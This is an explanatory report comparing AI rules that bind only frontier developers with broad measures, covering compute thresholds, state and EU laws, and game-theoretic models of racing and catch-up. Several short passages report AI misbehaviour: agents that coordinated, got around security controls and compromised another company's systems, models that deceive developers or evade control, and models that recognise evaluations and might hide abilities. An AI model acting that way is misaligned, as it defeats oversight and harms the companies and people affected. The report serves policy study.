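# Regulating Only Frontier AI Developers: Speed and Effectiveness Compared with Broad Measures

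## Narrow and broad AI rules, and what it means to slow development

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways. A narrow measure, whether mild or strict, binds only frontier developers, the few companies whose AI models are among the most capable of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A broad measure binds AI developers or users in general, or restricts inputs they all need, such as chips and data centres. People who want dangerous AI development to slow down disagree about which kind would slow it sooner and by more. A narrow measure has fewer opponents and requires monitoring fewer companies, but it leaves other developers free to continue the same work.

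### How companies train and use frontier models

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to process inputs. Training sets the parameters. First, a computer feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this across much of the written internet. Developers then train the model further on worked examples (fine-tuning) and on tasks it can pass or fail (reinforcement learning).

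Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in all of this. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, and the figure is a total and not a speed. A common rule of thumb for the main training run is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

A token is a word or a piece of one. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^26 FLOP. Three American states have written that number into law. Thirty thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second but achieving 40 percent of that in practice, would reach 10^26 in a little over three months. They would reach 10^25, the European Union's figure, in about ten days.

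Few organisations can own or rent that many tightly connected chips, which is much of the reason a handful of companies lead. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who summarised a series of expert workshops in 2023, noted that a small number of companies ran the large data centres where frontier models were trained. The biggest models of that time cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. For a given type of model, those trained with more compute have also been more capable, so new abilities tend to appear first where spending is greatest.

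Once a model works, the company can use it before anyone outside has access. This internal use may include having the model write code, run experiments or help train its successor. Deployment comes later, if at all, when the company makes the model available to outsiders. Customers usually access the model over the internet while the weights stay on the company's computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter the model.

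### Whom a rule covers, and how strict it is

Arguments about AI rules often confuse whom a rule covers with how much it requires. Someone who complains that a law covering only frontier developers doesn't slow development may be objecting to its weak requirements. In that case the remedy is stronger requirements, and extending the weak ones to thousands more companies would achieve very little.

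AI rules can be narrow or broad and mild or strict, and all four combinations exist, at least on paper. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is narrow and mild. It requires frontier developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risks, but according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, it "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Brookings, a Washington research institute, likewise described the law as a choice of transparency over restrictions on capability.

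SB 27, a California bill of December 2026, is narrow and strict. It would let a state agency limit the computing resources used for frontier research and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Its main limits would apply to fewer companies than SB 53 covers in principle. According to *Analyzing SB 27* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, those limits would apply only to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and development and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. A rule that applies based on features of the company, such as its spending, is entity-based.

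Colorado supplies the broad and mild case. In May 2026 legislators replaced the state's AI Act of 2024, which had never taken effect, with a statute on "automated decision-making technology", meaning software that processes personal data and produces scores, rankings or recommendations about individuals. The statute applies where such software materially influences a decision about someone's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers must document their product's intended uses and known limits. Organisations that use the product must notify consumers, explain adverse decisions within 30 days and offer human review on request. A landlord with a simple tenant-scoring program could therefore fall under the law, while a company that trained the world's most capable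 model would not if nobody used the model for such decisions.

The duties start on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay them, but Zweifel-Keegan still gave the same date on 20 November in *A view from DC* (2026). The rewrite also shows that legislators can change a law's duties without changing its coverage. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), Colorado lightened the duties and kept the broad coverage.

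A general moratorium is the plainest example of a broad and strict rule. In December 2025 the US senator Bernie Sanders called for a national halt to the construction of new AI data centres, which would affect every developer that needs more computing power, whatever it planned to build. A moratorium need not affect so many developers, though. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) described a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. A ban on one line of research can apply to everyone in law and still change the plans of only the few companies able to do that research.

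### How the laws pick out frontier developers

Toner and Fist pointed out that "frontier" can mean two things. It can mean the models at the current cutting edge, which change every few months, or every model above some fixed level of risk, which in time will include models far behind the best. They preferred to regulate the first group. Legislators have mostly set a fixed threshold of training compute instead, because compute is fairly easy to define and measure, and a developer can estimate it before training begins.

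SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses) trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model, so coverage can start before the model exists. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

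Most of the burden falls on that upper tier. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it tests its models for catastrophic risk, what it does about the results, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of internal use. It must publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new model. It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. A frontier developer below the revenue line must publish a much less detailed report for each model, with items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Both tiers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and neither may make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who raise concerns.

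Under the revenue test, a start-up with billions from investors but almost no sales could train a model as capable as any other and still stay in the lower tier, where it need not publish a safety framework. SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so the start-up would not risk a fine even if it skipped the limited report it must publish.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same two tests, in nearly the same words. The New York law leaves out companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. But both states go further than California in some ways. The RAISE Act, in the version published by the New York State Senate, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also forbids large frontier developers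 from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the state does not assess the model before accepting it.

Illinois has a similar filing duty and, unlike the other two states, also requires an annual independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must hire an auditor to check whether it has complied with the law's framework and transparency duties. The auditor may see unredacted documents and must have no financial interest in the company. The filing duty begins in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

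The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the European regime covers more models and a wider set of harms than any American state law.

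| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation |
| Revenue line for heavier duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
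| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Yearly from 2028 | Not mandatory |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

None of the three state laws sets a level of risk above which a company must stop training or hold back a model. If a company promises in its own framework to withhold a dangerous model, it can be fined for breaking that promise. How much the laws restrain each developer therefore depends on what it chooses to promise.

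A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reported only a handful of models above 10^26 FLOP in mid-2026, and cited forecasts of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those forecasts hold and the threshold stays the same, the state laws will cover a much larger group of models, many of them behind the frontier, while still missing any dangerous model that takes less compute. California's legislators anticipated the second problem, and wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. They also told a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year, though only the legislature can adopt them.

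A compute threshold also gives developers an incentive to avoid crossing it. Toner and Fist compared it with the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. They expected developers facing strict requirements to find similarly creative ways to count their compute.

The EU Act's "high-risk" rules apply to particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, scoring creditworthiness or marking exams, regardless of training compute. Anyone who supplies a system for one of these uses must manage its risks, document it and build in human oversight. A small model that sorts CVs can therefore be high-risk, while a far more capable model that a company keeps for its own research may not be. The Act is a broad law that also contains a narrow set of rules, so anyone who claims that it slows or fails to slow AI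 development needs to specify which part they mean.

### Which development counts as hazardous

Hazardous development is work that brings AI systems closer to enabling serious cyberattacks or biological harm, to escaping human control, or to recursive self-improvement. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do much of the research that produces their more capable successors.

Most of this list matches the state laws. All three define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

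The cyber hazard already exists. Anthropic's Mythos, released only in restricted form in April 2026, could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own, according to CSIS. Loss of control has also partly occurred. In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, a lawyer told Newsweek, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) coordinated, got around security controls and compromised another company's systems. The state laws count loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk.

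Recursive self-improvement differs from the other hazards because an AI system improving an algorithm does not itself harm anyone. The worry is that if AI systems do the research, dangerous capabilities could arrive faster than people can test for them or build safeguards. The catastrophic-risk definitions in the three state laws do not mention recursive self-improvement. AB 1, another California bill of December 2026, would require developers to assess it before internal use as well as before release. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsors both AB 1 and SB 27, wrote that full recursive self-improvement could possibly begin in 2027, though "there is great uncertainty".

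A rule confined to frontier AI would neglect many harms that people reasonably want governments to regulate. Algorithmic discrimination, disinformation and job losses do not come mainly from the most advanced systems, as Toner and Fist stressed. Colorado's law may help prevent unfair automated decisions. It is not meant to slow the development of dangerous capabilities, so not slowing it would not mean the law had failed at its own aims.

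### Four yardsticks

The time until a duty binds runs from the formal proposal of a measure to the day a company must change its conduct or face a penalty. The signing of the law falls between those two dates. Duties in the same statute can also bind at different times. In Illinois, a large developer must file its disclosure statement a year before it needs an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

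Speed in this sense has little value if the duty changes nothing important, so a second measure is how long the rule delays a hazardous capability. If the first developer to reach the capability without the rule would do so at time T₀, and the first to reach it with the rule does so at T₁, the delay is T₁ − T₀. Nobody can observe both dates, so any figure for the delay is an estimate that depends on assumptions about what companies would otherwise have done.

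The definition's reference to the first developer anywhere also matters. If a rule delays the leading company by twelve months, and a company outside the rule is four months behind and keeps its pace, the capability arrives only four months late. The company outside the rule develops it first, eight months before the delayed company.

Slowing development, often called pacing, means that the best models improve more slowly, both inside AI companies and outside them. Delaying a release does not by itself do this, because the company still has the model and can use it internally to build the next one. The delay may slow the company indirectly by cutting the revenue that pays for future training. It may also speed the company up, because chips that would have served customers can be used for experiments. Which effect is larger depends on how the company divides its compute, which SB 27 would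 require developers to report every month.

The share of the hazard covered is the fraction of hazardous development done by companies the rule binds. It can be very different from the share of companies covered. If three companies out of a thousand do nearly all of the dangerous work, a rule for those three covers 0.3 percent of companies but nearly all of the hazard. The share of the hazard covered shrinks as other developers catch up, or through leakage, when the work moves to developers or places the rule doesn't cover. A broad measure usually starts with a larger share, but leakage can reduce it too, for instance when work moves to countries that have not adopted the measure.

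Any gain from a measure has to be weighed against the harm it does to activity that is not hazardous, including money spent on compliance, useful products that arrive late or never, and harmless research that stops. When a measure is broad, much of this harm falls on bystanders. A halt to data-centre construction would delay a hospital's image-reading software along with the next frontier model. Narrow measures also do such harm, because frontier developers sell tools for translation, programming and medical research, and a strict limit on their computing power could slow those too.

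## The arguments and formal models for and against limiting rules to frontier developers

Much of the case for separate frontier rules goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation* by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), who gave three reasons for treating the most capable general-purpose models differently from other software. A new model may have a dangerous ability that its developer didn't expect and that tests miss. Once many people use the model, the developer can't reliably prevent misuse. Models can also spread quickly to people who get around the safeguards. All three are reasons to regulate the developer before release, and perhaps before training. The group proposed safety standards, duties to register and report, and an enforcement body that might license the development and deployment of frontier models. They also listed stricter standards that such models might later need, including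 avoiding large jumps in capability between generations, an early version of pacing.

Supporters of narrow coverage also argue that it is practical because there are few companies to watch. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number in the United States at five to ten. An agency with a handful of technical experts can get to know ten companies well, but not ten thousand. Supporters add that these companies can afford to comply, since a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can pay for an audit that would bankrupt a start-up.

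The political argument for limiting rules to frontier developers is that start-ups, universities and ordinary businesses have less reason to lobby against rules that exempt them. This argument is less certain than the others, because the few companies still covered, and their investors, have the money to lobby. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million worth of computing to train, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024, partly because its coverage was narrow.

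The case for regulating only frontier developers depends on severe risks appearing at the frontier first. If they do, a rule covering ten companies, for example, applies to the dangerous models before any other company has them. It helps little that those ten are easy to monitor and can afford auditors if the danger comes from a company the rule doesn't cover.

### Regulating the company instead of the model or its use

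Ball and Ramakrishnan preferred entity-based rules to rules that depend on how a company trained a particular model or how a customer uses it.

Their case against a training-compute trigger starts with o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI trained o1 to reason through a problem before answering, and it performed better when given more computing power for that reasoning. A training-compute threshold does not count that power. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP.

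The compute total is also hard to define. It isn't obvious whether it should include operations wasted on failed training runs that developers restart, compute spent on generating training data, or learning that continues after a model's release. Suppose a company uses a covered model to find a more efficient design, then uses that design to train a successor below the threshold. A law would need to specify whether the successor is covered too, and states might decide this differently.

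A law could cover any model with specified dangerous abilities, such as the ability to deceive its developer. But a company could then avoid its requirements by not testing for those abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought this especially harmful because the public depends on the companies' own tests for most of what it knows about such abilities.

Some risks come from how a developer operates rather than from any single model. A developer may protect an important algorithm poorly and lose it to a foreign government, or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. It may also run hundreds of small models together as one system. A rule that applies to the company can cover all of these risks, including during internal use.

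Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. SB 27 combines the same spending threshold with a compute test. A company might try to avoid the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. They replied that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to look through such arrangements, and that with so few companies at the frontier, an attempt would be easy to notice.

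Spending is still a proxy, because a company that copies the leaders could come close to the frontier for much less than $1 billion. The argument also addresses only which companies the rules should cover. The two authors said the same trigger could be used for anything from disclosure duties to the kind of constant inspection that nuclear power plants undergo, and they didn't choose between them.

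### Smaller models, specialised models and rules on use

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), California's governor, Gavin Newsom, objected to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also thought the bill regulated the models it covered too broadly, because it would have applied strict standards to even a large system's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone was using the system for critical decisions or in a high-risk setting.

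Specialised models can be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues described an experiment in which researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it found more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. They deliberately left such models out of their proposal. The purpose of a toxin-design tool makes its hazard plain, so legislators can write a rule for that kind of tool, but nobody knows in advance what a general-purpose model will be able to do. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) made a similar distinction for Britain, proposing a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI and separate defences against the misuse of biological design tools. Newsom's point is therefore a good argument for adding a rule on specialised models, and it counts against a frontier rule only if passing one makes the other less likely.

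General-purpose models behind the frontier are harder to deal with. A capability that only the best model has this year may later be cheap and widely available, and a rule for ten companies won't control it then. Ball and Ramakrishnan admitted they had no very good answer. If only a manageable number of companies had the dangerous capability, another company-based rule might cover them. Otherwise, governments might have to restrict who can possess powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They put more trust in hardening critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models. So a frontier rule is better suited to delaying the first appearance of a hazard than to containing it afterwards.

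Newsom's second complaint suggests regulating uses instead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, objected that this lets companies build unsafe systems and then relies on telling people what not to do with them. He saw no way to enforce such restrictions on users, let alone on the systems themselves. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that if training has left a model inclined to deceive people, its users will rarely be able to detect that, and some may be its victims.

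Rules on use can also be very broad. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025, would have required risk-management plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and business users of AI that affected access to jobs, banking, insurance and other services. It defined a decision so loosely that, on Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, an employer advertising a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because an algorithm would choose who saw the advertisement. The bill exempted small businesses from some of these requirements. Most of the paperwork it required would have had nothing to do with dangerous capabilities.

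### A model in which regulating only the users backfires

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, used game theory to study which part of the supply chain a safety rule should target. Their model has a regulator, a generalist that builds a general-purpose model, and one or more specialists that adapt it for particular uses. The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both. The companies then agree how to split the revenue, and the generalist builds the general-purpose model to some level of safety and performance. Finally, the specialist either improves it or walks away. If the specialist walks away, nobody earns anything.

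In the simplest version only safety matters, and revenue rises with the safety of the final product. Each company pays for its own contribution, at a cost that grows with the square of the contribution. If they split revenue equally and the other constants equal 1, each company's payoff is:

payoff = ½ × final safety − (own contribution)²

Without regulation, each company contributes 0.25 and final safety is 0.5. If the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49, the generalist can contribute nothing, because the specialist would rather do all the work for almost no gain than withdraw. Final safety drops to 0.49. The generalist is better off, while the specialist loses nearly all of its gain.

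The effect can be larger. With these numbers, any specialist-only floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to the level of the floor. If the floor is below 0.375, the generalist does better by ignoring the rule, and a floor of 0.5 or more can't reduce safety below its starting level. The table applies the same formula to several rules.

| Rule | Generalist contributes | Final safety | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
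|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Generalist 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Laufer and colleagues proved that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak floor on the specialist alone backfires. They also proved that well-chosen floors on both companies can leave both better off. Each company would like to promise more safety if the other did the same, but neither can trust the other's promise unless a law makes both binding. This may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

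The generalist in this model corresponds to a frontier developer. The model therefore supports including frontier developers in any safety rule, and gives no reason to think that a rule for them alone would backfire. But it suggests that combining such a rule with duties on users can achieve more than either alone.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions that customers will pay more for a safer product and that the specialist can add whatever safety the generalist left out. Mowshowitz, along with Ball and Ramakrishnan, would reject the second assumption for an AI model with a hidden tendency to deceive. If they are right, a rule for specialists alone looks even worse than it does in the table. The formal model also leaves out time and includes only one generalist, so it can't show whether any rule slows development.

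### When rivals outside the rule catch up

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) states the competitive objection that each company can slow only itself. A company that pauses alone may lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. The same is true of a group of companies under a narrow rule if someone outside the group is close enough behind.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues against the claim that a country must go without AI rules to win a race. That claim depends on three assumptions: that the lead gained by deregulating will last, that the rules slow developers enough for their removal to matter, and that reaching the frontier first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away. The second assumption is doubtful for duties such as disclosure and testing, which may take a frontier developer very little time. But this defence works only for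 mild rules, because a rule meant to slow the leaders by a year would also shorten their lead by up to a year.

A little arithmetic shows when this matters. The following model is an illustration and its numbers are not estimates. Suppose the leaders would reach a hazardous capability at time T₀, and a narrow rule delays them by D months. The best developer outside the rule is L months behind. It also learns from the leaders' publications and products, so a share c of their delay passes on to it. The leaders now arrive at T₀ + D and the outsider at T₀ + L + cD. The earlier of the two sets the date:

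delay of the first arrival = min(D, L + cD)

Suppose an outsider is six months behind the leaders, and a rule delays the leaders by twelve months. If the outsider learns nothing from the leaders (c = 0), the capability arrives six months late, and the leaders' other six months of delay have no effect on when it arrives. If half of the leaders' delay passes on to the outsider (c = 0.5), the outsider is delayed by six months, and the capability arrives twelve months late. With the same c, doubling the leaders' delay to 24 months makes the capability arrive 18 months late.

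The leaders still arrive first, and the rule achieves its full delay, as long as D is no more than L / (1 − c). That limit is six months in the first case and twelve in the second. Beyond that limit, each extra month imposed on the leaders adds only c months to the delay. When the outsider is six months behind, this objection therefore doesn't apply to a rule that delays the leaders by two months, but it applies strongly to a two-year halt.

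If engineers, investors and customers leave the slowed companies for the outsider, the outsider may speed up, which would make c negative. With c = −0.25, the twelve-month rule would delay the capability by only three months.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, developed a fuller model of a leader and a follower, intended mainly for rival countries. The follower makes some progress through its own research, at speed a, and each month it also closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap G by learning from the leader. If a stays constant and the leader stops completely, the follower draws level after:

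catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

The catch-up time is longer than the lag before the halt, because the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer. Gan took a lag of six months and a catch-up time of about twelve months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated that the follower would have to get about 80 percent of its initial progress from the leader. For a capability just beyond the point where the leader stopped, this corresponds to c = 0.5 in the simpler model, so using that convenient value already means assuming a very dependent follower. Also, c wouldn't stay constant through a long halt, because a follower that has caught up has nobody left to copy.

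Better security at the leading companies raises L, because an outsider that can copy less falls further behind, but it also lowers c, because the leaders' delay matters less to that outsider. In Gan's model the first effect is larger, so halving the rate at which knowledge spreads lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

The timing of a slowdown also mattered. Gan tested several rules that applied to the leader but not the follower. With no rule, the chance of a catastrophe, meaning a disastrous failure or loss of control of AI, was 80 percent. A monthly ceiling on the leader's risk raised it to 97 percent, and making the leader do its research with older models raised it to 87 percent. Both rules slowed the leader late, when its models were most dangerous, which gave the follower time to catch up with dangerous models of its own. A rule that spread the delay over the whole period,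 by limiting capability research to 5 percent of compute and giving 25 percent to safety, lowered the chance to 41 percent.

The size of these numbers depends on Gan's assumptions, which are a 75 percent chance of catastrophe from the leader alone at full speed, a follower that learns about safety half as fast, and an end to all danger once either of them finishes. The ranking is more useful than the percentages, and it suggests that a badly timed rule for leaders can be worse than no rule.

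### Binding one frontier company or all of them

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modelled three equally advanced companies competing for a commercial prize. Each chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. Moving faster improves a company's chance of winning but adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three, and each company counts only the damage to its own prospects. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

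Without a rule, the three companies each put half of their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. The best common rule lengthens this to 69 months and lowers the chance to 6 percent. If only one company has to follow the rule, the other two reduce the share of compute they put into capability research from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the improvement from the common rule.

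The contrast is greater when measured by the date of first arrival. If the rules bind only one company, the model's formula for arrival dates implies that the other two would finish after about 20 months, which delays the first arrival by about two months. Binding all three companies delays it by 51 months.

Most of the shortfall in risk reduction comes from assuming that each company contributes a third of the hazard. If the two unrestrained companies hadn't responded, the chance of catastrophe would have been about 61 percent, close to 57 percent. Restraining a company responsible for most of the danger would make a bigger difference. Gan also held each company's safety effort fixed and ignored its income from customers. The gap between racing and coordination shrinks when the assumed level of danger is lower.

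The common rule in this model applies only to three frontier companies, so it is a narrow measure. The result is a reason not to leave out a company already at the frontier, but it doesn't show any need to regulate the thousands of businesses behind it.

Companies outside a rule might also choose to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that watch each other and continuously adjust their speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading company gets too far ahead of safety research, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, both race. When it is high enough, the model has an equilibrium in which the company behind races until it catches up, and the leader pauses to let either its rival or safety research catch up. In that equilibrium, companies that are level with each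 other and not too far ahead of safety research both hold back.

An outsider that catches up may therefore choose not to pull ahead, but only if it thinks the danger to its own business is large. A developer that dismisses the risk will behave like the follower in the simpler model. It may also be the kind of developer that a voluntary arrangement leaves out.

### The cost of waiting for a broader rule

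Leaving nobody out solves the problem of catching up, but a rule can delay only the work that remains when it takes effect. Suppose a capability is A months away and a rule takes effect after W months. If the rule cuts the covered developers' speed to a fraction s of normal, the remaining A − W months of work take (A − W) / s months. The covered developers' delay is therefore:

D = (A − W) × (1/s − 1)

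If the rule halves the speed of the developers it covers, D equals A − W. The rule cannot delay a capability that has already arrived. The table assumes that the capability is 18 months away, that an outsider is six months behind, and that every rule halves the speed of the developers it covers.

| Coverage | Month the rule takes effect | Month the capability arrives | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders only, c = 0 | 6 | 24 | 6 months |
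| Leaders only, c = 0.5 | 6 | 30 | 12 months |
| Everyone | 6 | 30 | 12 months |
| Everyone | 15 | 21 | 3 months |
| Everyone | 18 or later | 18 | None |

A broad rule that took effect as early as the narrow one would be at least as good by this measure. If negotiating a broad rule takes nine months longer, the narrow rule is better even with a fully independent outsider. The two rules can also be adopted in sequence. A broad rule that needs 24 months would come too late on its own, but if a narrow rule has already delayed the capability from month 18 to month 30, the broad one takes effect six months before the capability arrives. This assumes that the narrow rule doesn't slow the broad one down or reduce support for it.

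### Whether narrow rules protect the largest companies

Critics of frontier regulation, some of whom Fudenberg and Koh cite, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. There is some basis for this suspicion, since Anderljung and colleagues included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Big companies can also spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over far more revenue than small ones, so imposing the same duty on every company favours them.

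That is an argument against broad rules more than narrow ones. When a law covers only companies that spend $1 billion a year, only established companies, not start-ups, pay to comply. Ball and Ramakrishnan considered this an advantage because it reduces the pressure towards a concentrated market.

This objection is also hard to reconcile with the last one. If a rule leaves rivals free to overtake the companies it covers, it isn't protecting those companies from them. The danger to competition is at the threshold, where a growing company takes on all the duties at once. A licence would make this worse if the regulator could refuse newcomers while existing developers carried on. A common speed limit raises a different problem, since it preserves every developer's relative position, including the leader's.

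Fewer competitors might mean slower development. In one version of Gan's three-company model, companies put 11 percent of their compute into capability research when there are two of them, 50 percent when there are three, and the maximum of 95 percent when there are four. But this result depends on how hazard varies with the number of companies. Under another assumption, companies can slow down as more of them join, even though the total risk rises. Favouring a concentrated industry on this basis would be rash, because concentration could also bring higher prices and private power.

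### Whether a mild rule gives false comfort

Newsom's warning about false security concerned coverage, but people who want much stricter limits worry that weak duties could also create it. Once a law exists, legislators may feel they have dealt with the problem. Campaigners have limited time, and working on a disclosure bill leaves them less of it to push for a halt. A company that must follow its own published framework also has a reason to promise as little as possible.

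On the other side, a government can't limit dangerous work until it knows who is doing it. Reporting duties and whistleblower protection make alarming behaviour more likely to become public, and test results can later trigger stronger rules. Campaigners also give up little by supporting a mild bill if no stricter bill is competing for the same votes. But tests may miss dangerous abilities, because models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated, and a sufficiently capable one might hide what it can do.

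There isn't much evidence on whether weak rules lead to strong ones. Strong rules have followed some weak ones but not others, and where they did, growing public concern may have produced both. Psychologists have tested a related idea, that people who agree to a small request become more willing to grant a large one, with mixed results. None of this gives either side much support. Broad rules can also create false comfort, and a mild law that covers thousands of companies may reassure the public even more than a narrow one.

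A mild measure can make development safer without slowing it. In September 2026 five leading AI developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits that sets no limit on speed. Gan used the three-company model to estimate the effect of such audits if they led every company to raise the share of compute it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent. In the model, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75 to 54 percent, but the companies responded to the lower risk by raising their capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute.

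Transparency may still make restraint easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh found that cooperation is harder to maintain when companies can hide their latest capabilities, because a company that stops cooperating can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Requiring companies to reveal internal capabilities would shorten that lead if rivals could see the disclosures. SB 53's summaries of internal-use risks are confidential, so rivals can't see them.

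## How many developers a narrow rule covers and how soon others catch up

How long a narrow rule delays a hazardous capability depends heavily on L, the number of months by which the best developer outside the rule trails the leaders, and c, the share of the leaders' delay that passes on to that developer. Researchers have measured something close to L many times, with results ranging from about two to ten months. They know much less about c. The rule also has to cover the leaders, whom legislators usually identify by training compute.

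### Models and companies above the thresholds

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, searched in mid-2025 for every publicly disclosed model trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold. It found 33, from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had trained 19 of them, and the other developers included Mistral, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Epoch AI estimated that only two exceeded 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold: xAI's Grok-3 and, much less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

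A company can be at the frontier and still fall below the American threshold. Epoch AI later estimated that training GPT-5, which OpenAI released as its flagship in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If that speculative estimate is right, GPT-5 didn't count as a frontier model under the law California's governor signed the following month.

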